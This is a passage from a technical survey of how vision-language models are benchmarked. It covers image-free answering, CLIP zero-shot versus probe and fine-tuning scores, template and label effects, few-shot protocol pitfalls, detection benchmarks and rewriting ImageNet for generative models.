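Benchmark designers have tried to filter out such questions. *Are We on the Right Way* introduced MMStar, built from 22,401 questions in six existing benchmarks. The designers gave each question to eight text-only models and kept the 11,607 questions that at most two models answered correctly. Three experts then chose 1,500 that depended on the image and covered a range of skills and difficulty. On MMStar, 22 text-only models scored between 7.2% and 26.4%, against 24.6% for random guessing. Some of the lowest scores probably reflect refusals to answer.

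*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is a filtered version of MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images. The team gave each MMMU question to four text-only models ten times and dropped any question that at least three of the models got right more than half the time. One question that a text-only model could answer asked for the five labelled stages of a virus infecting a bacterium, and only one option listed them in a plausible order. The team then sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions, raised the number of options from four to ten, and discarded 70 questions with no clear link to their image. They also made a second version of each of the 1,730 questions left, as a screenshot or photo with no separate text.

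OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 69.1% on the original MMMU validation set, 64.7% on the filtered questions with four options, 54.0% with ten options, and 49.7% on the screenshots. Most of the drop came from adding options rather than from removing questions that models could answer without the image. Extra options make lucky guesses rarer, but they also make a question harder for a model that has used the image to narrow the answer to two or three options.

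The filters were based on the text-only models of 2024, and newer models can answer some of the remaining questions without the images. Asadi and colleagues ran MMMU-Pro in a four-option form, where random guessing scores about 25%. The table shows three models' scores.

| Model | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% |

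Across six benchmarks, four frontier models kept on average 70 to 80% of their scores when they received no images. Random guessing would account for part of that. The rest may come from general knowledge or from published questions in the training data. Accuracy rose significantly when the prompt mentioned the benchmark's name, which suggests the models had some familiarity with the benchmark itself. GPT-5.1 did worse when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a guess, so a check that tells the model to guess can underestimate how many questions it can answer without the image.

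Other 2026 results also show that models can often answer visual questions without the image, though how often depends on the questions. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, gave five current models only the text of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. Their average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that at least one of five models was right without the image on 46.1% of 4,751 questions. GPT-5.5, one of the five, gave empty responses to 79% of the questions when it had no image, so the share might be higher under another set-up. In contrast, a model given no images passed only 4 of the 522 tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) on all three attempts, so it is evidently possible to write questions that need the image.

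Two attempts to clean up existing benchmarks reached different conclusions about whether questions that models can answer without the image affect how the models rank. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models got right without the image. This cut about three quarters of each of three benchmarks and changed the rankings on two of them. But the rule also removes questions that a model got right by luck. If three models chose independently at random among four options, it would remove about 58% of the questions, because $1 - 0.75^3 \approx 0.58$. The remaining questions are weighted towards those on which the models' first guess is wrong. On the cleaned microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from random choice among five options.

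Yuan and colleagues used a less drastic rule. They sampled eight answers from each of five models and removed a question if average blind accuracy was above 50%, or 80% for yes-or-no questions, which cut the pool by 40.7%. After they also filtered out questions that were too easy or faulty, the average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, but the ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Part of the drop comes from removing easy questions, so it doesn't measure blind guessing alone. With 27 models and repeated sampling, this is the better evidence on rankings, and it suggests that blind answers inflate scores much more than they reorder models.

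### What the score measures

Much of this exposure is deliberate. Developers pretrain on hundreds of millions of examples so that the model will have learned about most things a user might ask about. Training on thousands of beagle photos is not a problem for someone sorting pet photos, as long as the model did not train on the photos they want to sort.

If "zero-shot" means that the developers did not train on the test dataset, a zero-shot score is still useful despite the concept-frequency findings. Udandarao and colleagues are right that it isn't evidence that a model can recognise unseen concepts, but a user with ordinary photos doesn't need that ability. The score estimates how well the model will do, without further training, on things about as common in its training data as those in the benchmark, so it is a poor guide for someone who wants to identify rare flowers.

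CLIP's developers described the same limit. They wrote that CLIP tries to avoid the problem of generalising to unfamiliar data, rather than solve it, by training on so much data that nothing will be unfamiliar, an assumption they called naive. Their example was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They found almost no similar images in the training data, and CLIP's 88% accuracy was lower than that of a simple classifier trained on the raw pixels.

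The reply doesn't apply to copied test items or learned question styles, because a user's own photos and questions will be new. For generative models, an evaluator can estimate part of this effect by running the test again without the images. The MMStar paper calls the difference between the two scores the multi-modal gain. On MMMU, the 2024 model Sphinx-X-MoE scored 44.8% with images and 43.6% without, a gain of 1.2 points, while GPT-4V gained 8.5 points. The gain can understate a model's visual ability, since a question it could answer from either the picture or general knowledge adds nothing to the difference.

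They also proposed measuring leakage by subtracting the score of the text-only model that a vision-language model was built from from the vision-language model's own score without images. Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% without images and its text-only model scored 25.7%, a difference of 17.9 points. But the text-only model scored 35.1% when the prompt included two solved examples, which the designers used to reduce refusals and settle the answer format. More than half of the apparent leakage may therefore come from differences in how the two models respond to the prompt.

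## How do prompting, linear probes and fine-tuning change the score of the same model?

An evaluator can give the same pretrained model more or less help with a task. On ImageNet, CLIP scores about 71% with only a list of class names and about 85% with a classifier trained on 1.28 million labelled photographs.

### From class names to a prediction

CLIP compares a photograph's embedding with the embedding of one text per class, such as "A photo of a beagle." It scales every embedding to length 1, so the cosine similarity of two embeddings is their dot product. It then divides each similarity by a temperature $\tau$, which equals $1/s$ in the earlier formula, and applies softmax to turn the results into probabilities.

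Radford and colleagues started training with $\tau$ at 0.07 and did not let it fall below 0.01. At 0.01, small differences in similarity count for a lot. Suppose a photo shows a beagle, the only classes are beagle and basset hound, and the similarities are 0.24 and 0.25. Dividing by 0.01 gives 24 and 25, so

$$p(\text{beagle}) = \frac{e^{24}}{e^{24}+e^{25}} \approx 0.27,$$

and CLIP wrongly picks the basset hound. A different temperature would change these probabilities but not the winner.

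Now suppose that a second template, "A photo of a {label}, a type of pet.", gives similarities of 0.28 for the beagle and 0.23 for the basset hound. To use both templates, CLIP's developers average the text embeddings $t_1, \dots, t_T$ of each class and rescale the average to length 1. The similarity with the photo $f$ becomes

$$\cos(f, \bar{t}) = \frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_i \cos(f, t_i)}{\big\lVert \frac{1}{T}\sum_i t_i \big\rVert}.$$

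If the two texts for a class have a similarity of 0.9 with each other, their average has length $\sqrt{(1+0.9)/2} \approx 0.975$. The beagle's score becomes $0.26/0.975 \approx 0.267$ and the basset hound's $0.24/0.975 \approx 0.246$, which gives the beagle a probability of 89%. Each class still has one vector, so once the vectors are stored, classifying a new photo takes no more computation than with a single template.

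### Templates and class names

Radford and colleagues found that the prompt "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points compared with using the class name alone, and that averaging 80 templates added another 3.5. The first two scores in this table come from subtracting those gains from the final zero-shot score, which assumes that the best CLIP model gained as much.

| Help given to CLIP | ImageNet accuracy |
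|---|---|
| Bare class names | about 71.4% |
| "A photo of a {label}." | about 72.7% |
| 80 templates, averaged | 76.2% |
| Linear classifier trained on the full training split | 85.4% |

Across 36 datasets, using better prompt templates and averaging over several of them raised CLIP's score by almost 5 points on average, about as much as using four times the computing power. Templates help partly because internet captions are rarely a single word, so a bare class name is an unusual input for the text encoder. They can also clarify ambiguous class names. ImageNet, for example, has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds. If an evaluator enters both as "crane", their embeddings are identical and CLIP can only guess between them.

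In *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025) measured how class names and prompt templates change the score of SigLIP 2, a contrastive model from 2025. With class names alone, it scored 81.1% using ImageNet's original names and 83.5% using the list that CLIP's developers wrote to replace them. With a corrected version of that list, single templates scored between 79.9% ("a origami {class name}") and 84.5% ("itap of a {class name}", internet shorthand for "I took a picture of"). Averaging the standard templates gave 85.0%.

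The choice of template could also change which model scored higher. With "a bad photo of the {class name}", SigLIP 2 was 0.7 points ahead of OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, and with the video game template it was 2.7 points behind. With the templates averaged, SigLIP 2 was ahead by 0.6 points. But around 20% of ImageNet's labels have some problem, and on a subset with more reliable labels OpenCLIP was ahead by 0.4 points.

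Faulty labels can also mislead an evaluator who picks templates by accuracy. For the class "polecat", the best template was "a origami {class name}", which scored 84%, while the next best scored 52%. ImageNet contains no origami polecats, and only 32% of the images in that class have the correct label, so the template's success probably has little to do with polecats. Volkov and colleagues also calculated that using the validation labels to pick the best template for every class would raise accuracy by 5 points to 90.0%, but a user without labels can't do this.

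### What a class name is worth in labelled images

Radford and colleagues compared CLIP's zero-shot classifier with linear probes trained on the same CLIP features, using 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 labelled images per class, or the full training split. They used interpolation to estimate how many images per class a probe needed to match the zero-shot classifier.

On average over 20 datasets, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy matched that of a four-shot linear probe. Radford and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of a single example. A photo of a beagle on a sofa could be an example of beagles, sofas or living rooms, while the word "beagle" specifies the class.

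The number of training images per class that a linear probe needed to match zero-shot CLIP varied widely between datasets. The median was 5.4, but a fifth of the datasets needed many more, which raised the mean to 20.8. ImageNet needed 16, and the highest number was 184. On a flower dataset and on the satellite photographs of EuroSAT, zero-shot CLIP did worse than a probe trained on one image per class.

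With the full training split, the probe usually beat the zero-shot classifier by 10 to 25 points. Both are linear classifiers on the same features, so a well-trained probe's accuracy is a rough upper limit for zero-shot accuracy with any text. Zero-shot CLIP came within 3 points of the probe on only five datasets, and both classifiers were over 90% accurate on all five. The two scores had a correlation of 0.82 across datasets, so differences in probe accuracy account for about two thirds of the variation in zero-shot accuracy ($0.82^2 \approx 0.67$). Much of the rest presumably depends on how well the class names describe the images.

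Radford and colleagues preferred linear probes to full fine-tuning for comparing models. Fine-tuning changes a model's features, which can hide what the model failed to learn in pretraining. It also requires choosing many more settings, and even with linear probes, their comparison of 66 models on 27 datasets required tuning 1,782 classifiers.

In tests by Volkov and colleagues, zero-shot scores on ImageNet rose from 77.0% for CLIP to 83.0% for SigLIP (2023) and 85.0% for SigLIP 2. The researchers also classified photos using SigLIP 2's image encoder alone, giving each photo the most common label among the labelled photos most similar to it. This nearest-neighbour method scored 46.6% with one labelled image per class, 73.4% with ten, 82.6% with 100 and 86.6% with the whole training set. It needed between 250 and 500 images per class to match the zero-shot classifier. That figure isn't comparable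 with CLIP's 16 images per class, because nearest neighbours make poorer use of a few images than a linear probe does. The best supervised model in the study, EVA-02, reached 90.1%.

ImageNet's categories have common names, but several of the ten datasets in the FewTrans benchmark have unusual ones. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced FewTrans, in which each test has 2 to 15 classes and at most ten labelled images per class. Scores are averaged over 600 tests per dataset. On CIFAR-100, which contains everyday objects, fine-tuning raised a CLIP model's score from 92.9% to 94.9%. The same model gained more on datasets with less common class names, rising from 46.0% to 77.2% on plant diseases and from 38.7% to 54.8% on fungi, many of which have only Latin names. Fine-tuned DINOv2, which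 uses no text, did far better than CLIP on fungi, at 74.9%.

### Why the gain from adaptation did not carry over

Training a linear classifier on ImageNet raised CLIP's ImageNet score by 9.2 points, which Radford and colleagues equate to about three years of progress. They also tested the classifier on seven datasets that show the same kinds of object in different types of image, such as sketches, sculptures and video frames. Average accuracy on these fell slightly. It rose only on ImageNetV2, whose makers closely followed ImageNet's collection procedure. It fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R (artistic renditions), 3.8 on ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes), 2.8 on ImageNet Sketch and 1.9 on ImageNet-A (difficult photographs), and barely changed on the two video datasets.

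A likely explanation is that a classifier trained on ImageNet learns whatever separates the classes in those particular photos. If most of the lemons lie in fruit bowls, the bowl helps to identify a lemon in ImageNet but is no help with a pencil drawing. The zero-shot classifier comes from text, so it cannot pick up a habit peculiar to ImageNet's photographers. Radford and colleagues found this intuitive but wrote that they had no confident answer. Their best evidence is that the loss built up gradually. They measured "effective robustness", which is accuracy on the shifted data beyond what is normal for a model with the same ImageNet score:

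$$\rho(f) = \text{Acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{Acc}_{\text{ref}}(f)\big).$$

Here $\text{Acc}_{\text{ref}}$ is the ImageNet score, and $\beta$ is the trend line for ordinary ImageNet-trained models. CLIP's advantage was largest for the zero-shot classifier and shrank as the probe was trained on more ImageNet images. It was almost gone when the probe was trained on the full training split.

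Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, repeated the experiment and added end-to-end fine-tuning, which changes all of the image encoder's weights. They then tried a remedy called WiSE-FT, which takes a weighted average of the weights before and after fine-tuning:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}.$$

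The table gives percentage accuracy for the largest CLIP model, with $\alpha = 0.5$ for WiSE-FT. The last column averages accuracy over the four shifted sets shown and ObjectNet.

| Version | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ImageNet-A | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| Linear classifier | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 76.1 | 72.6 |
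| End-to-end fine-tuning | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| WiSE-FT (end-to-end) | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 79.9 | 76.9 |

End-to-end fine-tuning scored one point higher than the linear classifier on ImageNet and four points lower on the shifted sets. WiSE-FT, which averages the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights, beat the other three versions in every column. Averaging the weights of two networks usually produces a useless one, but Wortsman and colleagues think it works here because fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot weights and stays close enough to them that accuracy remains high at every point on the line between the two sets of weights. The two models also make different mistakes. When only the last layer changes, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs, and the zero-shot model tends to be more confident on shifted images while the fine-tuned one tends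 to be more confident on ImageNet. The average therefore tends to follow whichever model is more accurate on that kind of image.

An evaluator can't tell from ImageNet accuracy alone whether a fine-tuned model is robust. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model for ten epochs at two learning rates, and the resulting models differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on the shifted data.

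Fine-tuning for one kind of robustness can also reduce another. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested versions of CLIP that developers had fine-tuned to resist small malicious changes to an image's pixels. These versions scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on photographs of objects with misleading written labels, both below standard CLIP. SigLIP 2, which had no such fine-tuning, was the most robust in nearly all their tests.

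### Learned prompts and the choice of settings

CoOp, a method from 2022, uses a learned prompt, in which trained vectors replace the words of the template. The text for class $k$ becomes

$$t_k = g(v_1, v_2, \dots, v_M, \text{name}_k),$$

where $g$ is the text encoder and $v_1$ to $v_M$ are the vectors. The class name stays in the text, so an evaluator can insert the names of classes that had no training images and check whether the learned vectors still work.

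Luo and colleagues did this on FewTrans. The two columns below use different classes and so only comparisons down a column are meaningful.

| Method | Classes with training images | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 69.1% | 69.3% |
| CoOp | 80.1% | 66.8% |
| CoCoOp, a successor to CoOp | 81.5% | 64.4% |
| KgCoOp, another successor | 81.2% | 68.7% |
| Fine-tuning both encoders | 82.7% | 71.3% |

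All six prompt-learning methods in the study scored well above zero-shot CLIP on the classes they had trained on but below it on new classes, though KgCoOp's shortfall was within the margin of error. Some of these methods had beaten zero-shot CLIP on new classes in their own papers, which used easier datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning beat every prompt-learning method on both sets of classes, although one would expect it to overfit to a handful of images.

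The results of few-shot methods depend heavily on their learning rates, training lengths and mixing weights. For an image-only model trained on one EuroSAT image per class, Luo and colleagues tried nine combinations of settings and got average accuracies from 42.5% to 71.0%. Someone with one labelled image per class has no other labelled images for choosing the best combination. Many papers tuned on a large validation set from the same dataset, which Luo and colleagues call the "validation set illusion". They instead train once under each combination and average the outputs, which scored 70.2% in this example. One-shot accuracy on EuroSAT could also be below 50% or above 80% depending on which training images were drawn.

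Some papers even tuned on the test set. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* that the original version of Tip-Adapter, a popular method, chose its two main settings by searching on the test set, and that the protocol many papers adopted from CoOp includes extra validation images. *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) proposed a stricter protocol that lets a method use only its few training images and fixes the settings of older methods in advance, for example at the values their official code recommends.

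Li and colleagues then measured how much such tuning is worth for one family of methods. These methods represent a class by a blend of its text embedding $t_c$ and the average embedding $\hat{\mu}_c$ of its labelled images:

$$p_c(\lambda) = \lambda\,\hat{\mu}_c + (1-\lambda)\,t_c.$$

With four images per class on a food dataset, the best $\lambda$ was about 0.09, which puts nearly all the weight on the text. A statistical formula that minimises the expected error of the blended vector gave 0.96, and using that value lowered the score by 14.2 points. The formula treats the offset between CLIP's image and text embeddings as an error in the text, but the offset is much the same for every class and so hardly affects which class the model picks.

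Li and colleagues compared two ways of choosing $\lambda$ across 4,800 combinations of dataset, model, number of images, sample and prompt. Choosing it by hiding each training image in turn and checking the prediction came within 0.9 points of choosing it on the test set. CLAP and LP++, two simpler linear probes designed to need no validation data, beat even the blend tuned on the test set, by 1.9 and 1.5 points. The blends were Li and colleagues' own constructions, and published methods with more settings may have gained more from tuning on the test set.

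Using test labels in such a comparison can be defensible if they help only the rival methods. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) let rival methods that need a validation set choose their saved versions on the test set, and described their results as an upper bound. The new method did not use the test set this way, so the comparison favoured its rivals.

### Object detection in 2025 and 2026

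An object detector draws a box around each object and names it. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector finds more of the objects, places the boxes accurately and gives correct boxes more confidence than wrong ones. Open-vocabulary detectors, such as Grounding DINO, take class names as text, so they can run zero-shot. Older closed-set detectors, such as the YOLO family, detect only the classes they were trained on.

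*Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) collects 100 detection datasets with subjects that are rare on the internet, from X-rays to factory parts, and tests models with different amounts of training data on the same images. Grounding DINO scored 15.7 zero-shot (2.1 on the medical datasets) and 33.3 after fine-tuning on ten examples per class. A small YOLO model trained on the same ten examples per class scored 20.1. Pretraining was therefore a large advantage when examples were scarce, but YOLO models trained on all the data scored much higher, at 54.9 to 56.5.

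On an older and easier collection, ODinW-13, the same detector scores 49.2 zero-shot, so the gap between regimes depends on how unusual the test is. Scores on that collection also depend on which classes the prompt lists. Qwen2.5-VL, a generative model, scored 43.1 when its developers listed only the classes present in each image, but 30.9 when Robicheaux and colleagues listed all the classes, as detection tests normally do.

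Models reported as zero-shot can also have been pretrained on the benchmark's data. *Enhancing Open-Vocabulary Object Detection through Multi-Level Fine-Grained Visual-Language Alignment* (2026) describes a detector that scores 45.8 zero-shot on COCO, a standard detection benchmark, and 55.9 after brief fine-tuning. Two competing detectors with high "zero-shot" scores had included COCO in their pretraining, so their scores belong with the fine-tuned ones.

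A fine-tuned detector may also make little use of its language training. *RF-DETR* (2025) fine-tuned Grounding DINO on the 100 Roboflow datasets, once with the real class names and once with numbers in their place, and the results were nearly identical. The effect of fine-tuning may depend on the training method, though. In *Visual-RFT++* (2026), reinforcement learning on ten images for each of 48 COCO categories raised the average precision of two Qwen2-VL models by 18.3 and 7.3 points on 17 other categories. The prompt-learning methods on FewTrans had the opposite effect, but Qwen2-VL had more room for improvement than CLIP because its developers built it as a general chat model.

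How good a zero-shot score looks depends on the model it is compared with. *WasteBench* (Bekhouche, Zidi and colleagues, 2026) combines six datasets of rubbish photographed on conveyor belts, in streets, on water and from drones. A closed-set detector trained on one dataset kept on average only 18 to 48% of its accuracy on the others, and moving to another sorting plant reduced accuracy almost as much as moving to a different kind of scene. The best zero-shot detector, OWLv2, scored 42.4 on a version of mAP that accepts looser boxes, while two closed-set detectors trained on the other five datasets scored 36.8 and 45.3. Those two are the right comparison for a new plant with no labelled images, because a detector trained on the plant's own images doesn't exist yet. OWLv2 took 24 times as long per image as the faster closed-set detector.

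Bekhouche and colleagues also report that fine-tuning on 100 labelled images from the new site recovers 77 to 93% of the accuracy of a detector trained there. However, they chose when to stop training using the site's full validation split, which has 780 labelled images for one conveyor dataset. A manager with only 100 labelled images couldn't do this and might get a somewhat lower score.

### Solved examples in the prompt

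*Decompose, Compare, and Decide* (2026) describes the usual few-shot prompt for classifying images with a generative model. The prompt contains each example image with its class name, then the new image with a numbered list of the classes. A script reads the chosen number from the model's reply.

Solved examples in the prompt help less consistently than probes and fine-tuning do. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) compared zero-shot and few-shot prompts on 21 benchmarks, using models that had only been pretrained. The examples made no clear difference to small models, but larger models did progressively better with them, mostly on questions about spatial relations.

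Which examples the prompt contains can matter more than whether it contains any. *In-Context Learning for Wound Classification with Small Multimodal Language Models* (2026) tested prompts with between 2 and 20 labelled photos of wounds. Random examples helped little and unreliably, but examples similar to the new photo helped a great deal. *Instruction Distillation* (2026) cites earlier work that found the same for classes that are hard to tell apart. Finding similar examples requires searching a labelled collection for every question, so a prompt with four photos may draw on hundreds of labels. The wound study sensibly includes a baseline that takes a weighted vote among the retrieved photos without using the language model, since only the improvement over that baseline should be credited to the model.

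Giving models examples has often lowered their detection scores. *DetPO* (Gare, Peri and colleagues, 2026) tested generative models on 20 of the Roboflow datasets with class names alone, with class names and written instructions, and with class names, instructions and example images.

| Model | Class names | Plus instructions | Plus example images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (8 billion parameters) | 10.4 | 11.4 | 7.0 |
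| Qwen3-VL (30 billion) | 10.7 | 11.9 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.9 | 23.0 | 23.9 |

Gemini 3 Pro, by far the strongest of the three, was the only one to gain from the images. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (2025) may explain this. It studied seven models and found that they relied mainly on the text of the examples and made limited use of the images. It also found that instruction tuning could weaken a model's ability to learn from examples.

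Gare and colleagues got higher scores from the same images by converting them into text. Their method has the model describe each class from the examples, run detection on those training images, and revise the description based on its worst false alarms and misses. Together with a step that improves the confidence scores, this raised the larger Qwen3-VL from 11.9 to 21.6 and Gemini 3 Pro from 23.8 to 26.4. The final prompt contains only text, but it was developed using ten labelled examples per class, so a table should list the score as few-shot. Both scores are below the 33.3 that Robicheaux and colleagues report for Grounding DINO fine-tuned on the same 20 datasets, and far below the 50.1 of the team that won their 2025 competition.

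### Which score answers which question

| Practical question | Score to look for |
|---|---|
| How well will the model do today, with no labels? | Zero-shot, with a prompt written or averaged without target labels |
| Is it worth labelling a few images per class? | Few-shot, averaged over many samples, with every label counted |
| What can the model reach with plenty of labels? | Fine-tuned, on images like those in actual use |
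| Will it cope if the images change? | Zero-shot and fine-tuned scores, both on shifted data |
| How good are the features from pretraining? | Linear probe |

Comparing one model's zero-shot, prompted, linear-probe and fine-tuned scores is fair, and it is the only way to find out how much labelling data would improve the score. The comparison requires using the same test images throughout and counting all the labels, including those used to choose settings.

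Scores of different models are easier to misread, because they may come from different evaluation methods. CLIP with a linear classifier scores 85.4% on ImageNet, and SigLIP 2 scores 85.0% zero-shot. These scores are close, but CLIP's classifier was trained on 1.28 million labelled images. When both are tested zero-shot, SigLIP 2 scores 8 points higher. A table that mixes evaluation methods can hide real progress, or show progress where there is none if the new model is the fine-tuned one. The risk is greater for robot models, because most of their published scores come from fine-tuned versions.

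Judging a zero-shot model on a task that words can't convey is also unfair. CLIP did poorly at spotting tumours in images of lymph nodes, but Radford and colleagues doubted that a zero-shot test of this task means much, because hardly any human could do it without training either. A few-shot score is more informative for such a task, since a hospital that wanted the system would have some labelled images to give it.

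## What happens when a benchmark is rewritten for a new kind of model?

Researchers usually build a benchmark for the models of their time. ImageNet assumes a classifier with one output per category. CLIP can still be tested on it by matching photographs to class names, but a generative model writes free text, so an evaluator first has to turn ImageNet into questions. Earlier studies did this in different ways, and some found generative models far worse than CLIP-style models while others found them about as good. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) test the same models on the same photographs using several versions of the task, and attribute the disagreement to how the earlier studies converted the benchmark.

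### ImageNet as an open question or a list of 1,000 names

In the open-question form, the evaluator prompts the model for the most specific name of the main object and gives a few sample labels, such as "blue morpho butterfly". A text encoder embeds the reply and all 1,000 class names, and the class name nearest to the reply becomes the prediction. In the full-list form, the prompt contains all 1,000 names and the model has to return one. The evaluator can count a reply that isn't on the list as wrong or match it to the nearest name, as in the open-question form.

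The table gives accuracy on 31,250 photographs from 625 of the classes, scored against ImageNet's original labels.

| Model | Open question | Full list, exact match | Full list, nearest name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.9% | 75.4% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-VL (235 billion parameters) | 68.7% | 63.9% | 66.7% |
| InternVL3.5 (38 billion) | 59.2% | 64.1% | 64.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision (72 billion) | 62.0% | 43.4% | 52.7% |

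With the full list and exact matching, InternVL3.5 is 20.7 points ahead of LLaVA-OneVision. With the open question, it is 2.8 points behind. GPT-4o's lead over Qwen3-VL shrinks from 11.5 points to 2.2. The main reason is that some models keep to a long list better than others. LLaVA-OneVision gave a name that wasn't on the list for 26.8% of the photographs, compared with 0.9% for InternVL3.5. Matching these replies to the nearest listed name made roughly four in ten of LLaVA-OneVision's correct, so exact matching had partly measured how well models followed the prompt.

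Qwen3-VL's open-question score ranged from 57.7% to 68.7%, depending on which text encoder did the matching and whether the names were placed in CLIP's prompt templates. For each model, Kisel and colleagues used the encoder that gave the highest accuracy on the same photographs, so these scores are zero-shot except that the matching step was tuned.

Generative models can also take several photographs in one request, which saves money. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 42.6% with one photograph per request to 27.2% with ten, while GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL barely changed. But when all the photographs in a request came from the same class, GPT-4o rose from 75.8% to 86.0% and Qwen3-VL from 63.5% to 77.0%, because the models tended to give them all the same label. An evaluator who reads the files in class order could inflate accuracy this way by accident. This can't happen with a classifier that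 handles each photograph separately.

Nearest-name matching also has no good way to treat a reply that is correct but vague. Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, give the example of "conifer" for a Norway spruce. They place the reply and the true label on a tree of categories and compare the paths from the root:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|P \cap T|}{|P|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|P \cap T|}{|T|},$$

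where $P$ is the set of categories on the path to the reply and $T$ the set on the path to the true label. "A mode of transport" for a picture of a train gets a precision of 1, because nothing in it is wrong, and a recall of 0.75, because it leaves out the last part of the path. These scores separate vague replies from false ones, but they are a different quantity from ImageNet accuracy.

### Four options instead of 1,000

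Many evaluators avoid long lists of classes by turning each photograph into a multiple-choice question with the labelled class and three wrong options. A model that picks at random then scores 25%, compared with 0.1% on the full list.

If a model identifies a share $k$ of the photographs and guesses blindly on the rest, its expected accuracy with $n$ options is

$$A_n = k + \frac{1-k}{n}.$$

GPT-4o scored 74.7% with the full list on a sample of 625 photographs, one per class, so $k$ is about 0.747. The formula predicts 81.0% with four options, but GPT-4o scored 99.6% when the wrong options were random classes. Blind guessing therefore explains about 6 of the 25 extra percentage points.

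The other 19 come from wrong options that are too easy to rule out. Suppose the correct class is only fifth on a model's ranking of the 1,000 classes. The model gets the photograph wrong with the full list. With three random wrong options, it fails only if one of them is among the four classes it ranks higher, and the chance of avoiding all four is

$$\frac{995 \cdot 994 \cdot 993}{999 \cdot 998 \cdot 997} \approx 0.988.$$

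So the model would almost always get this photograph right in the easier form. Kisel and colleagues made the options harder in two ways. One used the classes whose names were closest to the correct one in BERT, an older language model. The other used the classes that the supervised classifier EVA-02 most often confused with the correct one.

| Model | Random options | Similar names | Classes EVA-02 confuses | Full list, exact match |
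|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 95.9% | 90.7% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 99.3% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| InternVL3.5 | 99.6% | 92.7% | 83.7% | 63.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 99.3% | 88.6% | 79.9% | 42.6% |

When the wrong options were chosen at random, four very different models scored within 0.4 points of each other. Choosing options whose names are similar to the correct answer helps only sometimes. For example, the names closest to "lens cap" include "swimming cap" and "shower cap", but those objects look nothing like a lens cap. The hardest options were the classes that EVA-02 confused with the correct answer. However, generative models tend to make different mistakes from supervised classifiers, so even these options may be easier for GPT-4o than the classes it confuses itself.

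### Corrected labels

As the tests of SigLIP 2 showed, ImageNet's labels are often faulty, and each photograph has only one label. In one example from Kisel and colleagues, the official label is "breakwater", the corrected labels are "albatross" and "mountain", and GPT-4o answered "seagull", which is not an ImageNet class.

The same research group has since relabelled all 50,000 validation photographs. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of the photographs show objects from more than one class, and 3.8% show no object from any ImageNet class. They count a prediction as correct if it matches any of the new labels, and leave out photographs without a label.

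| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Generative | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | Generative | 71.0% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 4 | Generative | 69.5% | 74.9% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | Contrastive | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| EfficientNetV2 | Supervised | 87.1% | 88.2% |
| EVA-02 | Supervised | 91.3% | 91.4% |

EVA-02's lead over GPT-5.4 falls from 18.8 points to 13.7, and SigLIP 2 overtakes EfficientNetV2. This is probably because supervised models trained on ImageNet have learned patterns in its labels, including which object is usually labelled when a photograph shows several. On photographs with a single object class and a wrong original label, GPT-5.4 matched the new label 46.1% of the time and EVA-02 35.6%, although EVA-02 was far ahead where the old and new labels agreed.

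The new scores can't be compared with a decade of older ones, because accepting any of several labels is more lenient. To restore a single label per picture, Volkov and colleagues also tested models on 38,628 crops that each contain exactly one labelled object. SigLIP 2 scored 78.9% on these crops, 10 points below its score on whole photographs, though some of the drop probably comes from the missing background. The relabelling may also favour some models slightly, because the annotators could consult model predictions while they worked. In an earlier check on disputed photographs, annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer, alone or alongside another label, in about half of the cases, but they rejected it in many others, so they were not simply copying the model.

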